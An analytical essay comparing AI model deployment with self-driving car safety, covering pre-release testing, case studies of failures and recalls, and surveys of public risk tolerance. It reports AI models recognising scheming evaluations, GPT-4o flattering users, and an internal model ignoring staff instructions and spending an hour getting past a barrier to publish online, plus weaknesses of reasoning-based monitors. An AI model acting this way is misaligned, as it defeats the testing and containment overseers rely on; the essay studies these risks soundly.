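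With Deployment Simulation, developers can make a numerical forecast for ordinary use and check it after release, which they couldn't do before. It can't provide the 30 million harmless conversations, though. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a harm that occurs once in 10 million is 50 times rarer. A run of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case of such a harm.

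### New abilities and determined attackers

A larger sample helps only if the old conversations contain whatever triggers the harm. People mostly ask a model for things they think it can do. If a new model is the first that can break into a company's network by itself, few old conversations will contain a request that would lead it to do so. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method works when models' capabilities change suddenly. Old conversations are less informative the more the new model differs from the old one, so Trager's objection to iterative deployment applies here too.

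Williams and colleagues suggest finding rare failures by oversampling the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Liu's simulator does with dangerous traffic. They acknowledge that this would still miss a new danger if old conversations don't bring it out.

Past conversations with a model are a poor guide to what an attacker will try next. If one prompt in 10 million gets past the model's refusals, ordinary users will hardly ever type it, but an attacker can search for it, use it every day and post it online. Robotaxis face less of this problem because few people on the road are trying to make them crash, so past traffic is a fair guide to future traffic.

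The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, and requests that other companies' software sends to the model. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid conversations that OpenAI keeps for research. Developers therefore still need red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

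Outsiders have trouble repeating any of this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see real conversations. OpenAI tried its method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from its own recent data. An outside group could therefore use public data to detect large differences between models, but not small ones.

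### Models that suspect a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, it labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues also had another AI model check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. In 26.8% of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In 62% of the scheming tests, it reasoned about oversight in some way, such as what an evaluator might like.

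A car on a test track doesn't assess whether the pedestrian in front of it is a dummy, but manufacturers have designed cars to cheat on other tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it, which researchers exposed by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Engineers had written that trick into the software. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so investigators have no line of code to look for.

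When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the situation was real, even though the suspicion may not have changed its behaviour. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether the suspicion affected its decision. Williams and colleagues warn that this may become harder, because future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent. Deployment Simulation has the same weakness, since it relies on written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception.

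### Misbehaviour rates without a human baseline

Deployment Simulation compares models with one another, not with people. GPT-5.4 had 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but Williams and colleagues don't report how often human researchers claim to have looked up something they hadn't. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the model's rate is better or worse than the human one.

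Comparisons between models still help anyone choosing one. In 64% of comparisons using WildChat, OpenAI correctly predicted which of two of its models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right half the time. But for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions after release.

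### A limit measured by perplexity

The thresholds in a company's framework bind only that company, while the limits that Altman and Brockman propose on how far AI may exceed people would apply to every developer that agreed to them. The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. Developers would first have to show how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the first limit nor what would count as passing the monitoring check.

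Developers would also need a common measure of capability. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a text has *N* words and the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The perplexity is then

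(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and developers can track it throughout training, but it is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted text less well than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it was still much worse than they were at most work. Developers could use perplexity to rank models against one another, but to set a limit, somebody would have to decide separately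 which score is dangerous.

Perplexity also doesn't always reflect dangerous abilities. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which can make it much better at hacking or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. That would help, but the other tests would have to catch the abilities that perplexity misses, and they can fail if testers don't find everything a model can do or if the model detects that it is being tested. Competitors would also have to trust each other's results. An outside body that ran the same tests on every company's models, as Liu and colleagues propose for cars, would make such an agreement easier to enforce.

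## Case reports of what could be stopped and undone

Tests before release miss some faults, so it matters what people can do about a fault once a system is in use. They may be able to stop the system, which prevents further harm, and to repair the harm already done, for instance by treating or compensating whoever was hurt. Sometimes they can also return things to their earlier state. A bank that sends a payment to the wrong account can often do all three. In the best-documented failures of self-driving cars and AI models, people usually stopped the system and repaired part of the harm, but rarely restored the earlier state.

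### A test car kills a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, so it wasn't strictly an automated vehicle, but the software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

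Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the safety driver to step in. It had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking. The driver's phone was streaming a television show, and the driver looked back at the road about a second before the impact. Each test car had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

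Uber stopped its road tests in every city the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing after nine months, with the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour.

Uber could easily stop its test cars because it owned them and had an employee in each one. The harm from the crash was also limited to one street. But the weakness was in the design and staffing, so the other test cars presumably had it too, and Uber kept 40 of them in Tempe alone.

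### Cruise leaves the dragging out of its report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. It braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

All 950 copies of Cruise's driverless software had this fault, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Cruise estimated that it could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the chance of at least one such collision was between 5% and 39%. Over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026, a fault like this would have caused about 3 to 27 such collisions. Test driving is very unlikely to reveal a fault this rare, but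 a large fleet will eventually encounter it.

Cruise could have grounded its cars the morning after the crash. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. But Cruise's staff didn't mention it when they briefed NHTSA and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day. They planned to rely on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash.

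California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) justified this on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. Concealment explains only part of the delay, since Cruise had spent about three weeks checking old driving data and simulations to see whether the fault could recur. However, officials who knew about the dragging could have insisted that the cars stay off the road in the meantime.

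People still disagree about whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which is evidence against a cover-up. But the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner GM, and it interviewed no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company met their conditions.

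Engineers had fixed the software by early November 2023. With the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The update couldn't undo the pedestrian's injuries. A correct report on 3 October might have let officials stop the other cars about three weeks sooner.

### Whether the safer company wins

Narayanan and Kapoor see Cruise's fate as part of a pattern in which safer companies have done better commercially. Of the four companies they compared, Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, Cruise was about to close, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They think safety helped cause the success, partly because regulators can take away a careless company's licence. If they are right, companies have a strong reason to be careful even where the rules are light.

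When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, but didn't mention Cruise's safety record (GM, 2024). This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because companies rarely say they are closing a business because it is unsafe. The suspension had also set Cruise back while Waymo kept growing, so it probably contributed to the competition GM cited.

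A bigger problem is that four companies are a very small sample. Nobody outside Cruise can calculate its crash rate, so even its ranking below Waymo depends on a few incidents and on reputation. The DMV also said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments had watched the full video without connection problems. If they hadn't, Cruise might have kept its permits longer, and its record would have looked better than it was.

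Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation applies best when people can trace a harm to the product that caused it, as they usually can after a crash. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the products do and market forces seem to have done little for safety. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. When a chatbot gives bad advice to somebody alone at home, the harm is harder to trace, as with social media, so a careless chatbot company may not lose its customers.

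### A fault in 3,871 cars

Waymo's cars have also had shared faults. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway construction zones six times, including five times on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

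Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It started updating the software on 16 June and had updated all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June. Waymo owns the cars, so it didn't have to wait for customers to install anything. This recall was Waymo's sixth, after others over flooded roads and illegal behaviour around school buses, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

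Waymo could stop the cars each time, but its first repair failed within a month. The second may not have lasted either, since in November California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones. The recall report describes no crash, though the cars had driven into places where road crews might have been working. Being able to stop a system is useful even when nobody knows how to fix it, but restarting it after a repair that only seems to work exposes the public to the same danger again.

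### Stopping as the hazard

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and a backlog.

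A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. On a normal day this is plenty. If a blackout produces 1,500 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and after three hours each new request has to wait 45 minutes. No single car has malfunctioned, but all of them depend on the same small group of people. (Waymo has declined to tell the city how many cars each remote worker oversees.)

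The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

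Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that staff might then have to free certain cars before others. That is hard if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a car that isn't sure what to do, and the Cruise car should have stayed where it was. But during the blackout, the stopped cars caused the harm. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Halting a fleet safely therefore requires somewhere for the cars to go and enough people to move them.

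Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It pointed out that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but it has been less open about the failures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company admitted to a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

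Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that the next blackout might come with an earthquake, a flood or a fire. Hundreds of frozen cars would then block the roads when people most needed them. The harm would be confined to the cities where the cars drive, but it could be much greater than the harm from any one crash.

### Four days of flattery

A shared fault in a hosted AI model can reach far more people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

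*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong. The update had done well in the company's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company decided to go ahead.

On 28 April, after users complained publicly, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. This took about a day, whereas Waymo took 13 days to update 3,871 cars. By this measure, a hosted model is easier to stop and correct than a fleet of cars.

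OpenAI restored the earlier version of the software, but that may not have undone the effects on users. Suppose that 400 million people used ChatGPT that week, and that one in a million did something harmful because the chatbot had praised the idea. That would be 400 people around the world, and OpenAI couldn't compensate most of them because it would probably never hear about them.

The episode also shows a limit to how much competition can improve safety. In the trial, users preferred the version that OpenAI later considered unsafe. Public criticism then pushed the company in the right direction, but only because flattery is easy to notice and mock. A fault that pleases users and is harder to see might stay in a popular product much longer.

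### A deleted post that others had already read

In July 2026 OpenAI described the internal model it had paused access to. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one was built to work for long periods and often kept trying.

In one test, staff told a model to post its results only to an internal channel. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way past the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, then published its work.

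The post described a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly took it down, but other people competing for the record had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the post and built on its discoveries. OpenAI could stop its model and withdraw the post, but it couldn't take the idea back. The idea did no damage and may have been useful, but deleting the post would have achieved just as little if it had contained a serious security flaw or a recipe for a pathogen.

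Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. In one of the minor cases, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The damage would probably have been limited to that machine, so the label is defensible. Still, people who grade failures by their results will count some as minor only because luck limited the damage.

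OpenAI restored limited access and, as of its July account, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks. It saw the experience as support for iterative deployment, which is fair because the model had only a few monitored users when it misbehaved.

### Pauses in August and September

After a different unreleased model gained access to outside systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During that time it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

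A month later, OpenAI had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk*. The two incidents may have had different causes, but August's repairs were evidently not enough, much as Waymo's April measures hadn't been enough for construction zones. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It can also halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

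Those 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In earlier failures, most of the delay came before that point.

| Failure | From the first known case to the stop | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's fatal crash | 1 day | Very little, because the harm was obvious |
| Cruise's dragging | 22 days in California, 24 elsewhere | Checking whether it could recur, while officials lacked the facts |
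| Waymo in construction zones | At least 9 days in April, 1 day in May | Seeing that separate events had a common cause |
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 4 days, plus a day to restore the old version | Deciding that the complaints were serious |

OpenAI's new procedures for training runs are much faster. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. A run could therefore continue for an hour after the first detection, about as long as the July model took to get past its barrier.

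The hour also doesn't include the time before the monitors notice a problem. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes doesn't always reveal the model's real motives. Pachocki said OpenAI knew about this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

If a company is slow to take faulty automated cars off the road, crashes increase roughly in proportion to the delay. At Cruise's highest estimate, the fault in its cars would have caused one dangerous collision per 10 million miles, so three more weeks on the road added few expected injuries. An AI model that can copy files, publish results or break into other computers may do most of its damage in the first hour, so stopping it the next day might prevent little of the harm.

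### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's update because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. The Chinese company Moonshot can't do this with its Kimi models, because it publishes their weights. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make thousands more. Moonshot can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

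Open weights have advantages that can be easy to overlook when releases are judged by whether they are reversible. A hospital or university that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms, and outside researchers can examine it closely for faults. These benefits may easily outweigh being unable to recall the model if its fault is an ordinary one, such as flattery, but they are much less likely to do so if it can help with an attack that kills many people.

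Open models also reduce how much other companies can achieve by holding back. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. If a developer withdraws a hosted model after finding that it is dangerous, people may therefore be able to download something similar within a few months, without the developer's safeguards.

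Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on some of a hosted model's abilities even if its weights never leak. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

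Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even as one factor, it weakens the claim that developers can undo a hosted release. Switching off the original model doesn't affect the models that others have trained on its answers, and those models may not refuse the same requests. Cars have no close counterpart, since riding in a robotaxi doesn't give a competitor enough information to build one.

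### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Developers can't take back an ability after it has spread, so they may try to gain time beforehand. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

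The interval was about two months, compared with nine for GPT-2. During those months, Anthropic knew which organisations had the model and could have withdrawn it from any of them. It also had time to build safeguards for the public version. These are advantages over releasing the model to everyone in April.

It is harder to establish how much safer the interval made anyone else. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws to fix them, whereas attackers also need to exploit them. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic had good reason to keep the model from attackers, but the selected organisations may have gained less from early access than the size of the jump suggests.

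After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to write a fix and everyone else has to install it. Suppose half of the computers that still have the flaw receive the fix each month. A quarter of the original number would still be exposed after two months, and fewer than 2% after six. On this assumption, two months of restricted access would have left much of the work unfinished, and what happened after June would matter more. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep attackers from using its full ability until the fixes had spread.

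They also had to do so before an open model caught up. With a gap of six to seven months, one could expect an open model to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability around October or November 2026, or somewhat later if Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead. Anthropic's staged release therefore gave defenders at least two months and perhaps more than six, depending on how well the safeguards worked.

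Nobody can know what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model at once. A low number of serious attacks between April and June would be good news, but attackers might have been slow to use the model anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of flaws that the selected organisations found and fixed in that time with the number at similar organisations that had no access.

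### What survivable failures can show

People who favour iterative deployment can find much support in this record. Nearly every failure appeared while somebody could still stop the system, and most led to a specific correction. Uber's fatal crash led to emergency braking, the blackout led to better information about power cuts, and the July model led to monitoring that looks at a whole sequence of actions. Several of these faults would have been hard to find in advance. Finding Cruise's would have taken tens of millions of test miles, and OpenAI's testers had liked most of what they saw in GPT-4o.

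But this record includes only failures that people noticed and survived, so we can't learn much from it about failures that go unnoticed or that nobody survives. People could stop all eight failures in it: Uber's crash, Cruise's dragging, the construction zones, the blackout, the flattering update, and OpenAI's three incidents in 2026. Even if these were a random sample, the share of failures that nobody can stop could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. They aren't random, because companies and journalists had to discover them and write about them. A failure that stayed hidden would be missing from the list, and if the first failure of a very capable system were final, as Yudkowsky fears, nobody would be left to record it.

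The case for expecting the next failure to be survivable too is stronger for cars. A car can only hurt people near it, and a company has only so many cars in a city. These limits hold even for faults nobody has thought of, although the blackout showed that many cars together can cause larger and stranger harm than one. Thousands of ordinary crashes also show what a typical failure looks like.

AI models have no such physical limits. The July incident was harmless because the model published a training method and not something dangerous. The same kind of failure can have worse results if the next model is more capable, and Trager's worry about large steps between models applies to safeguards as well. The record therefore decently supports gradually releasing hosted models whose worst failures resemble flattery or bad advice. For models that might cause irreversible disasters, it gives almost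 no basis for estimating *p*, the reduction in risk that the break-even rule depends on.

Developers can get more evidence without waiting for an accident. They can practise stopping a system, measure how long it takes, and have somebody try to defeat the attempt. OpenAI continually tests its own containment, which is a step in this direction, but outsiders would learn more if the company published how often those tests fail. San Francisco's supervisors have similarly asked Waymo to work with city agencies on emergency plans and communication before the next blackout, with the help of a federal grant.

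## Surveys of public tolerance, and the question of consent

Kalra feared that a crash might turn the public against automated vehicles and halt the industry. That risk depends on how much harm people will tolerate from a machine. Several researchers have surveyed people on this, and most of the answers are far stricter than RAND's 10%.

### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, asking some about cars with human drivers and others about self-driving cars. Each person rated the acceptability of several death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The share who accepted a rate fell steadily as its logarithm rose, so one can work out what rate a given share of people would accept for each kind of car. That rate was 75% to 80% lower for self-driving cars than for cars with human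 drivers.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found much the same among 549 people in South Korea. Half accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but only about one per 450,000 from self-driving ones. In a follow-up, 120 young South Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risks as readily as a similar group accepted those of an average human taxi driver, although they were more afraid of it. The follow-up tested only one safety level, so people might have accepted a taxi three times as safe just as readily.

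The absolute figures are harder to believe than the ratio. South Korea's actual road death rate was more than eight times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times, yet most of these people presumably still use the roads. Half of the Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about a hundred times safer than current traffic, but they wanted nearly as much from human drivers, so the figure is weak evidence about their attitudes to machines in particular. The ratio is more useful because a general reluctance to call any death acceptable affects the answers about both human drivers and self-driving cars.

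Waymo's cars may already meet this standard for injuries. An 82% reduction makes them about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on the streets where they operate. But the fourfold to fivefold figure concerns deaths, and nobody can tell yet whether the cars meet it.

### Why people ask more of a machine

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 873 Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer.

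Many people think they drive much better than average. In one survey, the typical respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. To such a person, a car that is 10% safer than average seems more dangerous than their own driving. Some respondents may be right about their driving, since very bad drivers raise the average accident rate. But when a second survey asked people to rank themselves, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, so many respondents probably overrated themselves.

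People also demand more safety from a machine than from another person. In a third study, with 1,925 participants, the average participant wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that people tend to overrate their own driving. These participants then rated themselves lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

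A further reason may be what psychologists call betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, even though the second would fail or harm about half as many people. Companies that market automated vehicles mainly on safety may therefore worsen the reaction to each crash.

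### Riding in one and allowing one

British surveys by the consultancy DG Cities suggest that public tolerance of imperfect automated vehicles depends heavily on the question asked. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci reports that 37% of 1,000 people surveyed in December 2024 would use an automated vehicle as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This rose to 57% for one slightly safer and about three in four for one much safer. But according to TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*, when DG Cities asked whether people would support the widespread use of automated vehicles if serious injuries and deaths fell by 5%, nearly three-quarters said yes.

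That is far from the 11% in Shariff's survey. The surveys come from different countries and years, but they also asked different questions, and a person can want a vehicle on the road without wanting to ride in it. RAND's policies concern what a government should allow, so the British question about widespread use is more relevant to them. The British question also states the benefit, which may matter because people know little about current road casualties. On average, Suraci's respondents guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, but the actual number was 29,711.

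People may also become stricter when they have time to think. The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in which 84 people questioned experts and discussed the legal "careful and competent" standard. Most rejected the average driver as a benchmark, and they accepted the legal standard only once they understood that it was higher. They mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates. A car with an excellent crash record could therefore still fail their test if its driving looked careless.

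Opinion in the US is more hostile. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adult citizens, 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own town and 31% supported them. But 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. Someone who opposes driverless taxis because they think the cars crash more often than human drivers may want no higher a standard than Waymo already meets.

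Riding in a driverless car may make some people more comfortable with the idea. In a Pew survey reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 40% of people who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. However, people who were already comfortable are more likely to have taken a ride. Among US drivers overall, comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025 (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026). Waymo expanded during those years, so public wariness doesn't necessarily lead to the backlash that Kalra feared.

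### Polls about AI

Surveys about AI often ask how concerned people are. Older adults, women, people with less formal education and political conservatives tend to express more concern, according to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026).

Such answers measure how people feel about AI. Someone who is concerned might want to delay the next model by a month or to ban it, and someone who is very concerned might put the risk of extinction at 1% or at 50%. Unless a question mentions a benefit, a human baseline or a rate of harm, we can't tell from the answers what risk people would accept. Pew's question about comfort in driverless cars has the same limitation.

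A better question would describe one use and give the failure rates of both the AI and humans. For example, it could ask whether people would accept a medical chatbot that gave dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, if nurses on a helpline did so in one in 8,000. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* also notes that research on attitudes to AI and research on views of driving safety have developed largely in isolation, which may be one reason the methods have not spread. The acceptable extinction risks in Jones's and Bostrom's models don't fill this gap, because they are calculated from assumed preferences rather than reported by survey respondents.

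The method Liu and colleagues used would also need to change before anyone applied it to catastrophes. If 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people died in scattered accidents each year, each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000. A yearly 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone dies at once gives each person the same risk. Survey respondents who were told only the risk per person couldn't distinguish the two, though many people would find the second much worse.

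### Harms that a person would not have caused

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, explain why someone might sensibly refuse an AI system that does less harm than people do. Their main example is a clinic deciding whether its doctors should use AI to look for cancer in scans. They score the clinic's decision as

Σ (*p* × *U*) + Σ (*p* × *d* × *C*)

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome, and *U* is the value of that outcome regardless of how the doctor reached the decision. *C* is the extra credit or blame when the AI changed the decision, and *d* is the chance that anyone finds out it did.

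In the example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Doctors miss 55 of these cancers without the AI and 40 with it.

| What the AI changes | Patients per 1,000 | Chance that anyone finds out | Credit or blame each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor finds a cancer they would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 |
| The doctor misses a cancer they would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 |
| The doctor raises a false alarm they would have avoided | 70 | 10% | −2 |
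| The doctor avoids a false alarm they would have raised | 90 | 1% | +5 |

Counting only outcomes, the score rises from 0.18 without the AI to 0.40 with it. Including credit and blame lowers it by 0.25, almost entirely because of the ten missed cancers. The clinic ends up at 0.15, lower than if it had never used the AI. A missed cancer usually leads to an inquiry, but a correct diagnosis rarely does.

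These numbers are all invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the clinic also reviewed its successes, so that people learned of about a quarter of the cancers the AI helped to find, using the AI would be worthwhile again. Lehner and Yeo also simulate a clinic that acts on the AI's confident cancer warnings but ignores its all-clears. This policy removes nearly all the blame and keeps much of the benefit.

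The clinic's fear is rational given how others will react, but its patients would be better off if it used the AI. Lehner and Yeo present Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian as a real case of this kind, in which one freak accident outweighed good statistics. The example is weak because Cruise supplied the statistics, and California suspended the company partly for misrepresenting the accident.

For general-purpose AI, the same formula may give the opposite result. Harm from a chatbot's advice is hard to trace, so *d* may be close to zero. The developer then escapes most of the blame and may release a system too readily. Lehner and Yeo describe a similar case, COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to predict whether offenders will reoffend. They think it has stayed in wide use, despite doubts about its accuracy, partly because nobody can tell what a judge would have decided without it.

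### People who never agreed

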